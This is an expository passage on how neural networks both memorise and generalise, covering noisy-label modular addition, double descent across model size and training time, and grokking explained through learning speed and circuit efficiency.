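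A linear model, which has one weight per input number, cannot both learn the teacher's rule and memorise the facts. If its weights match the teacher's, it gets half of the facts wrong. If the weights change to fit the facts, they move away from the teacher's and the model generalises less well. Adjusting weight decay can only reduce one error by increasing the other.

Surplus parameters remove much of the conflict. Farné and colleagues pass the input through a large number of fixed random units with a nonlinear response and train only the output weights. With infinitely many units, the model's answer becomes a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. For their purposes, this similarity can be written as

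K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ measures the overlap between two inputs, and μ₁ and μ⋆ depend on the type of unit. The overlap is 1 for identical inputs and only about 1/√d for two different random ones. For different inputs, ρ² is therefore about 1/d, which is negligible when d is large. The second term matters only when the input is itself a training example. The model can use it to correct its answers on the facts while barely affecting its answers on new inputs, which depend on the first term. One set of output weights can thus contain both the rule and the exceptions.

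Whenever μ⋆ is above zero, the model can store every fact if the weight decay is close to zero. How well it then learns the rule depends on the balance between the two terms. For training with squared error, Farné and colleagues' result for the best balance can be rearranged as

μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

With 10% facts, the ratio is 0.94, so the storage term should be about as strong as the rule term; with 50% facts, it should be 5.3 times as strong. At the best balance, the model stores all the facts and has the lowest generalisation error possible for this type of model with squared error, at any weight decay. For example, with 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, its generalisation error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. If the storage term is weaker, the model generalises best with some weight decay, which makes it lose some of the facts.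 If the term is stronger, the model stores all the facts but learns the rule less well.

With a finite number of random units, this model can store the facts perfectly only if it has enough of them. Adding units beyond this capacity threshold does not turn the model into a lookup table. In the examples that Farné and colleagues plot, more units make it easier to keep both errors low at once.

As the data grow, these models' generalisation error falls in proportion to 1/√α, while the best possible method achieves 1/α. Storing the facts does not cause the slower rate, because with squared error the rate is the same at every strength of weight decay, including strengths at which the model loses facts. It is not known whether another network could store the facts and still reach the faster rate.

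The theory describes only the end point of training, not which solution develops first. It also assumes that the internal units stay fixed, whereas real networks learn theirs. Farné and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on CIFAR10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. They trained networks on this task, froze everything except the output layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of weight decay. With random, untrained units, the output layer that was best at telling new cats from dogs got a substantial fraction of the car labels wrong. With the units of a trained four-layer network, the best output layer still got every car label right. The experiment is easier than the theoretical task in one respect, because cars look quite different from cats and dogs, so a network can store their labels without disturbing the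 boundary between the two animals.

### Modular addition with wrong answers

Researchers know what the generalising solution to modular addition looks like, so they can look for it inside a network that has also memorised wrong answers. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 97. In their main example, they used half of the 9,409 possible sums for training and gave 35% of these a random answer. A network that always follows the rule should therefore score about 65% on the training data.

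| Weight decay | Final training accuracy | Final test accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Near 100% | Near 100% | The network learns the rule and stores the wrong answers |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | It learns the rule and stores some of the wrong answers |
| 15 | About 65% | 100% | It learns the rule and gives the true answers even for the corrupted sums |
| 20 | Chance | Chance | It learns the rule, then loses it as the weights shrink towards zero |

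Without weight decay, the network learned the rule but also kept the wrong answers it had stored. With moderate weight decay, it first reached high accuracy on both training and test sums, and only afterwards lost the stored wrong answers. When there were too few training sums or too many wrong answers, it stored all the training answers and did not learn the rule.

The generalising solution consists of units whose weights rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. Doshi and colleagues measured how regular each unit was by breaking its weights down into waves of different frequencies, with strengths c₁, c₂ and so on, and calculating

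periodicity = Σ|cₖ|⁴ / (Σ|cₖ|²)²

This measure is high when one frequency dominates and about 1/97 when all are equally strong. In networks where the rule and the errors coexisted, the units split into a group with high values and a group with low values. Removing units one by one, starting with the lowest, reduced accuracy on the corrupted sums but left test accuracy high. Starting with the highest reduced test accuracy, while the network still gave the wrong answers it had memorised. Largely separate circuits therefore handled the rule and the exceptions in these networks. Weight decay and dropout increased the number of periodic units and reduced the number of others. Batch normalisation, which rescales the units' outputs during training, left the memorising units in place but reduced their influence.

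The separation is less clean in some networks. Liu and Lu used a different hidden unit, the common ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs, and removing whole units helped much less. But when they kept only the strongest frequency within each unit, test accuracy became nearly perfect, even after training with 80% wrong answers. Each unit apparently contained part of the rule along with parts of the stored errors. The filter could not have created the rule by itself, because correct sums also require the waves to be aligned with each other, and training had already aligned them. A network may therefore have learned much of the rule even when its test accuracy is low.

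Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved mathematically, in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, that ordinary training can lead a network to both memorise and generalise. They analysed a two-layer network trained by gradient descent to classify points in two classes, some of them mislabelled. The network first fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, without generalising well. With more training, it reaches nearly 100% test accuracy while still fitting every wrong label.

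### Consequences for the three accounts

Like the random-label experiment, these results show that a network can learn a rule before its storage is full. Doshi and colleagues' network had about 145,500 weights, not counting biases. Even if every answer in its training set had been random, storing them all would have taken only about 31,000 bits, or 0.2 bits per weight, which is about a quarter of the lowest storage rate in the earlier measurements. The network had room for every answer and stored the wrong ones, but it also learned the rule. Storage still limits how many exceptions a network can keep, as in the Rules-and-Facts model.

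The learning-speed account explains why image classifiers learn shared patterns before they fit random labels, and why stopping training early can prevent them from memorising. It explains results on corrupted addition less well. The network fitted the training data first, which should have left little loss to drive it to learn the rule. It learned the rule anyway, even without weight decay, so learning one solution first does not necessarily prevent a network from learning the other.

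Doshi and colleagues' results with weight decay fit the solution-cost account best. As weight decay increases, the penalty for storing the errors should become too large before the penalty for the rule does, and the network did lose the errors before the rule, even though its fit to the training data became worse. The networks trained without weight decay are harder to explain with this account, as were Zhang and colleagues' classifiers.

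## Double descent across model size, data and training time

When researchers enlarge models past the interpolation threshold, test error rises near the threshold and then falls again, often to below its earlier minimum. If networks generalised because they lacked the room to memorise, larger models should do worse on new examples. Test error can also rise and then fall while a single network trains, and in that case the evidence suggests that learning speed is the cause.

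### Enlarging the model

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one experiment, they set a network's hidden units randomly and trained only the output weights, using 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. With 10,000 hidden units, one per example, the network fitted the training data but could not classify new digits at all. As they added more units, test error fell below the best value any smaller network had reached, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many units.

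They also trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer, this time on 4,000 digits. The interpolation threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Training pushed each of the network's ten outputs towards an exact target value for every digit, which makes 40,000 values to match. Picking one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, so the labels contain about 13,300 bits in total, or 0.33 bits per parameter. The lowest storage rate in the earlier measurements was more than twice that, so the threshold is not the point at which the network runs out of room for the labels.

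Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to smaller weights. When a model has just enough units to fit the data, only one setting of the output weights does so, and it usually needs large weights that cancel each other at the training points but not between them. With more units, many settings fit, and their procedure chose the one with the smallest weights. They illustrated this by fitting curves through ten points. The size of the weights, scaled for the number of units, fell from about 695 with 40 random units to 159 with 4,000, and the curve was visibly smoother.

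Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in more realistic networks. They trained ResNet18s (18-layer image classifiers), five-layer convolutional networks (CNNs) and transformers for translation, each in a range of widths. They trained the image classifiers on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which have 10 and 100 classes. In some runs they mislabelled up to 20% of the training images.

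| Data and network | Wrong labels added | Test error peaks as size grows | Test error peaks during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | None | No | No |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 10% to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR100, ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR100, ResNet18 | 10% to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR100, CNN | None | Yes | No |
| Translation, transformer | None | Yes | No |

On CIFAR10 with correct labels, the ResNets' test error levelled off around the threshold instead of rising. Adding wrong labels turned this plateau into a peak. Anything that made the training data harder to fit, such as wrong labels, more examples or artificially varied images, moved the peak towards larger models.

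### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues needed a measure that would account for all these shifts. They define the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no error:

EMC(T) = the largest n for which T's average training error on n examples is at most ε

In practice they set ε to 0.1. They hypothesise that when EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, any change that raises it lowers test error. When EMC is close to the number of examples, raising it may lower or raise test error. They acknowledge that the hypothesis is informal, because they have no principled way to choose ε and cannot say in advance how wide the critical region will be.

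Like effective capacity, EMC increases with training time. This lets one hypothesis cover both model size and training time, but a low EMC can mean either that a network has too few weights or that it learns too slowly.

Unlike effective capacity, EMC counts examples with their real labels from the training data. A network that has learned modular addition can fit any number of correct sums, so its EMC is unlimited even if it has stored none of them. An EMC above the number of examples therefore does not prove that the network could have memorised them. EMC reflects storage more closely when labels are wrong, because no rule predicts those labels.

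The hypothesis also implies that more data can make a model worse. Adding examples moves the threshold towards larger models, so a model that was well past the threshold may end up at it. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in German-to-English translation, where some transformers had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 examples than on 4,000. Training on four times as many CIFAR10 images did not improve CNNs of certain sizes. More data still helped models that were well away from the threshold.

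### A worked example: linear regression

Linear regression is the simplest model with double descent, and its error follows an exact formula for large data sets. Each example has p input numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. The inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally and are uncorrelated. The model has one coefficient per input and learns from n examples. If several sets of coefficients fit equally well, the model uses the one with the smallest overall size, which is also what gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

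Let γ = p/n be the number of parameters per example, r² the sum of the squared true coefficients (the strength of the signal) and σ² the variance of the noise. The excess error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the noise-free answer on new inputs. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove that as p and n grow with γ fixed, it approaches

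σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1

The table gives the results for r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. A model that always predicted zero would have an excess error of 1.

| γ | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Excess error | Squared size of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
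| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

The peak comes from the noise. At γ = 0.5 there are two examples per coefficient, which averages out much of the noise. Near γ = 1 there is little averaging, and the model has to match nearly every noisy label. Some combinations of the inputs barely vary within the training set, so using them to match the labels takes very large coefficients, which cause large errors on new inputs, where those combinations vary more. At γ = 1 the formula gives an infinite error. Past γ = 1, the model can spread the same fit over more coefficients, so each can be smaller and the noise adds less error.

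In this example, the error in the second descent never falls as low as in the first. The lowest error past the threshold is 0.75, at γ = 2, which is three times the error at γ = 0.5. With still more parameters, the error rises again towards 1, because n examples can determine only n of the p directions in which the inputs vary, and the model misses the signal in the rest.

Every model with γ above 1 fits all its noisy labels exactly, so the second descent here is also not a move from memorising to learning the rule. Between γ = 1.1 and γ = 2, the error falls only because the stored noise does less harm, even though the share of the signal that the model misses grows from 9% to 50%.

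The formula also shows that more data can increase the error. With 1,000 coefficients, the excess error is 0.75 for 500 examples but 2.59 for about 909. It is still 2.25 for about 1,111 examples and falls to 0.25 for 2,000.

With other kinds of data, the largest models can be the best. Hastie and colleagues describe a case where many inputs are all noisy readings of a few hidden variables. Each extra input adds information about those variables, so error can keep falling however many inputs there are. They note that this resembles the behaviour of neural networks. The lowest error can also lie past the threshold if small models leave out inputs that affect the label.

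Hastie and colleagues show that penalising large coefficients, as weight decay does, lowers the error at every value of γ when the penalty has the best strength. When some relevant inputs are missing from the model, the penalised model can do best near γ = 1, where the unpenalised one does worst. Having just enough parameters to fit the data is therefore harmful only when nothing stops the model from using large coefficients to fit the noise.

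### Does this refute the capacity account?

Like the random-label experiment, these results rule out the capacity account as a general explanation. Test error usually falls as networks grow far beyond the size they need to fit the data, so a shortage of parameters cannot be why these large networks generalise.

A shortage of capacity could still explain generalisation in other cases. In Morris and colleagues' language models, test loss fell on the other side of the peak, where the data exceeded capacity. Double descent is therefore compatible with two routes to low test error, one in which the network has too little capacity to fit every detail and one in which it has plenty.

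One reply is that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of a model's complexity. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined the experiments that Belkin and colleagues ran on models other than neural networks. One experiment used decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves. Belkin and colleagues added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging several full-sized trees. The horizontal axis of their plot therefore tracked the number of leaves up to the peak and the number of trees after it. When Curth and colleagues varied the two numbers separately, neither produced double descent. They could also move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

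In linear regression, the effect of adding parameters also changes at the threshold. Curth and colleagues prove that past this point, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The model condenses its p inputs into n combinations without using the labels, where n is the number of training examples, then fits one coefficient to each combination. More inputs improve the combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n. By changing how they added parameters, Curth and colleagues produced several peaks in test error, including some past the usual threshold.

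They propose counting effective parameters instead. Each of these models predicts a new label by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is n times the average sum of the squared weights. A model that always predicts the mean training label gives each label a weight of 1/n, so it has one effective parameter. A model that copies the label of the nearest training example has n effective parameters. In the regression example, this measure equals n times the error from noise divided by σ². It is 10n at γ = 1.1, n at γ = 2 and n/9 at γ = 10, so past the threshold the model becomes simpler as it gains parameters. The double descent curves that Curth and colleagues studied become ordinary U-shaped curves when plotted against effective parameters.

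Curth and colleagues did not test deep networks, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applies the measure to neural networks trained on CIFAR10. There, the effective number of parameters on new images also decreases past the threshold. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using effective dimensionality, which reflects how many directions in weight space the data firmly determine. For a ResNet18, double descent in test error coincided with a rise and fall in effective dimensionality.

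This reply preserves the classical idea that overly complex models generalise badly, but not the capacity account. A larger network can still store more arbitrary data, even if the function it learns is simple. Effective parameters describe the solution training found but do not explain why training found it. The usual explanation is a preference for small weights, which is closer to the solution-cost account. However, Belkin and colleagues describe this preference as a conjecture for deep networks.

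Double descent is also rarer in practice than these experiments suggest. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. One likely reason is early stopping, ending training when performance on held-out data stops improving. Nakkiran and colleagues found that stopping at the best time often removed double descent, although ResNets trained on correctly labelled CIFAR100 images still had a peak in test error.

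### Double descent during training

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s of different sizes for thousands of passes over CIFAR10 with 20% wrong labels, and found that the way test error changed during training depended on the size of the network. In small networks, test error fell throughout training. In medium-sized ones, which could only just fit the training data by the end, it fell and then rose. In large ones, it fell, rose until training error was almost zero, and fell again. With 10% wrong labels, some networks ended with a lower test error than at their first minimum, so stopping there would have given a worse result.

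Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak in test error during training through effective model complexity (EMC), the largest number of examples a training procedure can fit with almost no error. EMC grows as training goes on, and test error peaks when it passes the size of the training set. This is a version of the capacity account in which capacity grows with training time.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, offer a different explanation, in which parts of the model learn at different speeds. In linear regression they could calculate how much each input contributes to the error after t steps of gradient descent. For an input with standard deviation s, true coefficient θ and step size η (how far each update moves its coefficient), the contribution is approximately

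s²θ²(1 − ηs²)²ᵗ + (σ²/n)(1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ)²

The θ term is the signal the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks over time. The σ² term is the noise the model has absorbed, and it grows. Together they make a U-shaped curve, which reaches its lowest point sooner when ηs² is large.

In their example, one input has s = 1 and θ = 1.5, and another has s = 0.15 and θ = 10. Both matter equally, since s²θ² is 2.25 for each. But with a step size of 0.05, the unlearned part of the coefficient shrinks by 5% per step for the first input and by only 0.11% for the second, about 44 times less. The total error falls while the model learns the first input's coefficient, rises as that coefficient fits noise, and falls again once the model learns the second.

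This approximation holds when there are many more examples than parameters. A model in this regime cannot fit noisy training data exactly, however long it trains. It can still show double descent during training, so double descent does not require passing the interpolation threshold.

Heckel and Yilmaz then increased the step size for the slow input until both curves reached their lowest points at the same time. This eliminated the double descent and reduced the model's minimum error.

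They tried the same idea on two of Nakkiran and colleagues' networks, using CIFAR10 with 20% wrong labels. In the five-layer CNN, calculations at the start of training indicated that the final layer would learn much faster than the convolutional layers. Reducing the final layer's step size removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. In ResNet18, reducing the step size in the later half of the layers also removed the double descent.

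### Fast and slow features

Other solvable models support this explanation. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, analysed a linear model in which noise affects only the features it learns quickly. The features it learns slowly are noise-free and informative, so learning them late in training brings the error back down. In this model, double descent requires a minimum amount of noise, but with too much noise the late improvement does not make up for the damage the noise causes.

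Both predictions held for ResNet18s trained on CIFAR10. Stephenson and Lee saw no double descent at any width when fewer than 2.5% of the labels were wrong. At the standard width, test error was lowest at the end of training when between 2.5% and 5% of the labels were wrong. When 10% were wrong, double descent still occurred, but test error was lower at its first minimum than at the end of training.

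They also removed the double descent in two ways. First, they kept only the 100 strongest patterns of variation in the training images, which account for 90% of the variance. The double descent vanished, as it should if slow features cause it, but the network became less accurate because the discarded detail was useful. Second, they trained the network normally, then replaced its final-layer weights with a directly calculated approximation of the values they would reach after unlimited training. This removed the double descent at every noise level they tried and gave equal or lower test error.

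Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reduced the process to two quantities. In their model, a linear "student" learns from examples labelled by a linear "teacher", and some features are much stronger than others. The error on new examples is

error = ½(1 + Q − 2R)

where R measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's, and Q measures how large they are. An untrained student has R = Q = 0 and an error of one half, and a perfect one has R = Q = 1 and no error. When the fast features overfit, Q grows without a matching gain in R, so the error rises. When the student learns the slow features, R increases and the error falls again. If the slow features are extremely weak, the student hardly learns them in any realistic time and stays overfitted.

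Pezeshki and colleagues' theory also predicts how weight decay should change the curve, and experiments with a ResNet18 and 15% wrong labels matched the prediction. With strong weight decay, the network learned the fast features without overfitting. With moderate weight decay, test error fell and then rose, because the penalty prevented the network from learning the slow features. Double descent appeared only when weight decay was weak. The comparison is qualitative, and they acknowledge that a linear model leaves out much of what happens in a deep network. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) finds that adding one more linear layer introduces another possible cause of double descent.

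### Why changing step sizes is evidence for speed

Changing the step sizes doesn't change how much a network can store, so if a peak in test error disappears when only the step sizes change, the network's size alone cannot have caused it.

The EMC explanation could still account for the CNN and ResNet results, because a network with a slow final layer fits fewer examples in a given time and so may not have reached the threshold yet. That reasoning does not work for the regression example, where Heckel and Yilmaz removed the double descent by making the slow part faster. Stephenson and Lee's replacement of the final layer is also evidence against the EMC explanation. They report that test error does not peak when this procedure passes the point where it can fit the whole training set, and they describe the procedure as a counterexample to the hypothesis.

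There is therefore good evidence that speed matters, but it concerns the speeds of different features or layers. The learning-speed account compares a memorising solution with a generalising one, and these do not correspond neatly to fast and slow features. In Heckel and Yilmaz's regression, every input's coefficient fits both signal and noise.

Double descent may also have different causes across model size and training time. In standard theory, as model size increases, predictions first vary more from one training set to another, then less, which produces the peak in test error. Heckel and Yilmaz measured this variation in the CNN during training and found that it only increased.

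### Representation and readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied double descent by dividing a network into an encoder, which turns each input into a list of numbers (its representation), and a readout, the final layer that turns this list into an answer. To judge the encoder separately, they trained a new final layer on its representations using correct labels. They also measured how well the representations separated the classes and whether updates to the readout moved it towards the correct labels or the wrong ones.

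The new final layer was more accurate than the network's own readout on both training and test images, so the network's representations contained useful information that its readout was not using. While test accuracy was dropping, the representations also separated the classes less well. As test accuracy recovered, the wrong labels came to dominate the updates to the readout. Without wrong labels, both the double descent and these other effects disappeared.

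These findings agree with the earlier experiments about where the problem lies. Heckel and Yilmaz removed the double descent in the CNN by slowing the final layer, and Stephenson and Lee removed it in a ResNet by replacing the final layer. But the recovery looks less like late learning of useful features than the linear models suggest. The network seems to have still been storing wrong labels during much of the recovery. Its accuracy may have improved because the way it stored them began to interfere less with its other answers, although Chou and colleagues did not test this. They inferred the speeds of the two parts from measurements and did not change them in this experiment, so their causal evidence is weaker than the step-size results.

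### Noisy labels as a stand-in for memorising

Double descent during training is an imperfect model of a network that moves from memorising to generalising, because the order of events is different. As in Arpit and colleagues' experiments, the network learns general patterns first and stores the wrong labels afterwards. Its predictions later recover, but it keeps the wrong labels. A rule never replaces a memorised list, and the final network contains both, like the networks that learned modular addition along with wrong answers.

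Another reason for caution is that none of the runs with correct labels in Nakkiran and colleagues' main comparisons showed double descent during training. If the second descent came from the late discovery of a rule, it should not need wrong labels.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that label noise is only a stand-in for data that a model cannot easily express. They imagine replacing random wrong labels with ones that follow a formula too complicated for the network to learn. The labels would then contain no true noise, but the network would behave the same way. Two results support this argument. Nakkiran and colleagues found peaks with increasing model size on correctly labelled CIFAR100 images and translations, and Heckel and Yilmaz simulated a two-layer network that showed double descent during training on noise-free data. On ordinary image labels, though, there is little sign of the effect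 without added noise.

Modular addition tests the original question much more directly than noisy images do, because a network can answer unseen sums reliably only if it has learned the rule. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that when the training set is small, enlarging the network first lowers accuracy on unseen sums and then raises it. With 3,000 training examples, the dip was more pronounced for a harder rule, (a + b)² in modular arithmetic. The paper attributes the pattern to competition between memorising and generalising circuits. Like other experiments that vary only network size, it does not show whether capacity or learning speed determines the outcome.

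Pezeshki and colleagues suggest how different learning speeds could make a network truly move from memorising to generalising. If the fast features alone can fit the training data, the network may never learn the slow ones, or may learn them only after a very long time. They mention grokking as an example of such a delay.

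## Grokking: why the generalising solution arrives late and then wins

In grokking, a network generalises long after fitting its training data. The change from memorising to generalising can happen within a single run, on data with no wrong labels. Both the long delay and the eventual change need explaining.

### The first experiments

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to complete tables of mathematical operations, such as division modulo 97 or combining two permutations. They represented each number or permutation as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the symbols relate only from the equations. They trained on a random share of each table and tested on the rest.

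In the best-known run from "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, or about 4,700 equations. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy was still barely above chance at 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become close to perfect.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. For permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues measured the median time to reach 99% test accuracy. When they trained on about 25% to 30% of the table, each 1% of data they removed increased this time by 40% to 50%. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and tended to fall as they removed data. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. The simplest version of the learning-speed account is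 therefore wrong to assume that generalisation time is constant.

The networks only memorised the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when they trained on 95% of the table. Of the changes to training that Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most. It more than halved the data the networks needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives.

### The circuit behind modular addition

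In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network adds after it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on about 3,800 sums modulo 113, which is 30% of all such sums. It fitted these sums quickly but generalised only after about 10,000 passes through them.

The network treats addition as rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles, and a full turn corresponds to wrapping round from 112 to 0. To answer a + b, it gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

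score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is the number of turns around the circle for every 113 steps. In their main network, k took the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 60 + 70, the correct answer is 17, since 130 − 113 = 17. With c = 17, every angle is a whole number of turns, so all five cosines equal 1 and the score is 5. With c = 18, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. (The real network weights the five terms slightly differently.) A single frequency could leave some wrong answers with scores close to the correct one, but several frequencies together separate them.

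Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by editing the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The frequencies a network uses vary from run to run. Varma and colleagues say they are typically the strongest ones in the random starting weights, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes their emergence to a "lottery ticket mechanism".

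Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs at each stage and measured how much worse its answers on the training sums became. They also measured how well the network did with only those frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, training and test loss hardly changed, but removing the frequencies harmed performance more and more. The network was gradually relying less on stored answers and more on the circuit, and its weights were shrinking. Test loss dropped suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the weights shrank sharply and the memorising part of the network disappeared.

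The generalising circuit grows for thousands of passes before test accuracy jumps, while the memorising part probably still distorts the answers to unseen sums. Generalisation time, as measured by test accuracy, therefore includes both the time to build the generalising circuit and the time to remove the memorising one. The method requires knowing the final circuit, so it could not have predicted when test accuracy would rise.

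### Circuit efficiency

Nanda and colleagues suggested that weight decay drives these changes, because the generalising circuit fits the data with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues turned this idea into a theory with testable predictions. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the output it produces with weights of a given size.

A network converts its outputs into probabilities, so even when every training answer is correct, larger outputs make the network more confident and reduce the prediction loss further. Larger outputs usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other, even though the network's answers to the training examples stay the same.

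According to Varma and colleagues, grokking requires the following sequence:

1. The network learns the memorising circuit quickly, so training accuracy rises and test accuracy stays low.
2. The generalising circuit develops more slowly.
3. The generalising circuit is more efficient, so weight decay shifts strength to it from the memorising circuit.
4. Test accuracy rises once the generalising circuit dominates the outputs.

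They used a simple simulation to test whether these ingredients are enough. It had two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all examples and the other only on the training examples. Gradient descent could change only how strongly each table affected the output. Each strength was the product of two adjustable numbers. The gradient for one number is proportional to the other, so a table with a tiny starting value gained strength slowly.

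| Weight size for equal output: generalising table | Weight size for equal output: memorising table | Learning speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Generalising table slower | Test loss falls late, as in grokking |
| 4 | 2 | Generalising table slower | Test loss never falls |
| 1 | 2 | Equal | Test loss falls along with training loss |

The delay disappeared when the two tables gained strength equally fast, and the switch to the generalising table did not happen when that table was less efficient than the other. The simulation has no storage limit. It shows that these conditions can produce grokking, but not that they hold in real networks.

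The rule becomes the more efficient solution only with enough data. Each new sum makes memorising less efficient, whereas a network that already computes addition answers the new sum correctly without any change to its weights. For a handful of sums, memorising is more efficient than computing, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

Varma and colleagues measured the two efficiencies in separate networks. They used random labels to get networks that could only memorise, and large training sets to get networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit. To produce outputs of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, while the generalising networks did not. But efficiency varied widely between runs with different random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more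 efficient than some generalising ones. Memorising random labels may also take different weights from memorising real sums early in a grokking run.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The critical size implies that a network could lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues observed this effect, which they call ungrokking, in networks trained on the full table of sums modulo 113. Once the networks had learned the rule, the researchers continued training them on only part of the table. If that part was small enough, the networks kept perfect accuracy on it, but their test accuracy collapsed.

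Networks often forget when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. Test accuracy fell from high to almost zero over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. The range was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because stronger weight decay penalises both circuits more without changing which is penalised less. Most of the nine other tasks they tried gave the same result.

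Learning speed alone does not easily explain ungrokking. The network starts with a solution that already fits every remaining example, so there is little prediction loss to push it towards memorising them. A preference for smaller weights explains why it memorises them anyway. Varma and colleagues suggest that the same preference may affect in-context learning, in which a model solves a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Some transformers lose this ability late in training when there is no weight decay.

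Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of them, though the theory doesn't require this. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures in 200 runs from random starting weights, with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six runs ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%, a result they call semi-grokking. In many others, test accuracy stayed at an intermediate level for a long time before reaching 100%. One network stayed at about 55% for ten million passes, then generalised fully as the size of its weights suddenly dropped. They speculate that training had found a second, more efficient version of the generalising circuit.

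The two experiments give different critical sizes. Networks that started from random weights and semi-grokked to about 70% test accuracy had about 2,000 training sums. Networks that started with the rule and ungrokked to about 70% had only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined where training ends, the starting point would make no difference. Some of the gap may come from unfinished training, since Varma and colleagues expect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more time. But on small training sets, networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch had not found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

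One of the team later said in an online discussion that their attempts to make quantitative predictions had largely failed. For example, they had expected the size of a circuit's weights and the size of its outputs to follow a power law, but almost all of their evidence seemed to contradict this. The theory correctly predicted that ungrokking would happen and that weight decay would not move the transition, but it cannot yet predict how much data or time a network needs.

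### Speed, cost and capacity

These results support the view that learning speed explains the delay and cost explains the change, at least in networks with weight decay.

A shortage of storage explains neither the delay nor the switch to the general rule. Nanda and colleagues' network had about 227,000 weights. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, the lowest storage rate in the earlier measurements, it could hold about 178,000 bits. The answers to its training sums contain about 26,000 bits, and those to the full table about 87,000. The network had room for every answer but still replaced its stored answers with the rule. The number of weights stays the same throughout training, so it cannot explain why the network changes partway through.

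The critical dataset size is a tiny fraction of what the network could store. At that size, the 800 to 2,000 answers contain roughly 5,500 to 13,600 bits, or 0.02 to 0.06 bits per weight. This weakens the argument that the network faces a soft capacity limit because stored examples use up a limited resource.

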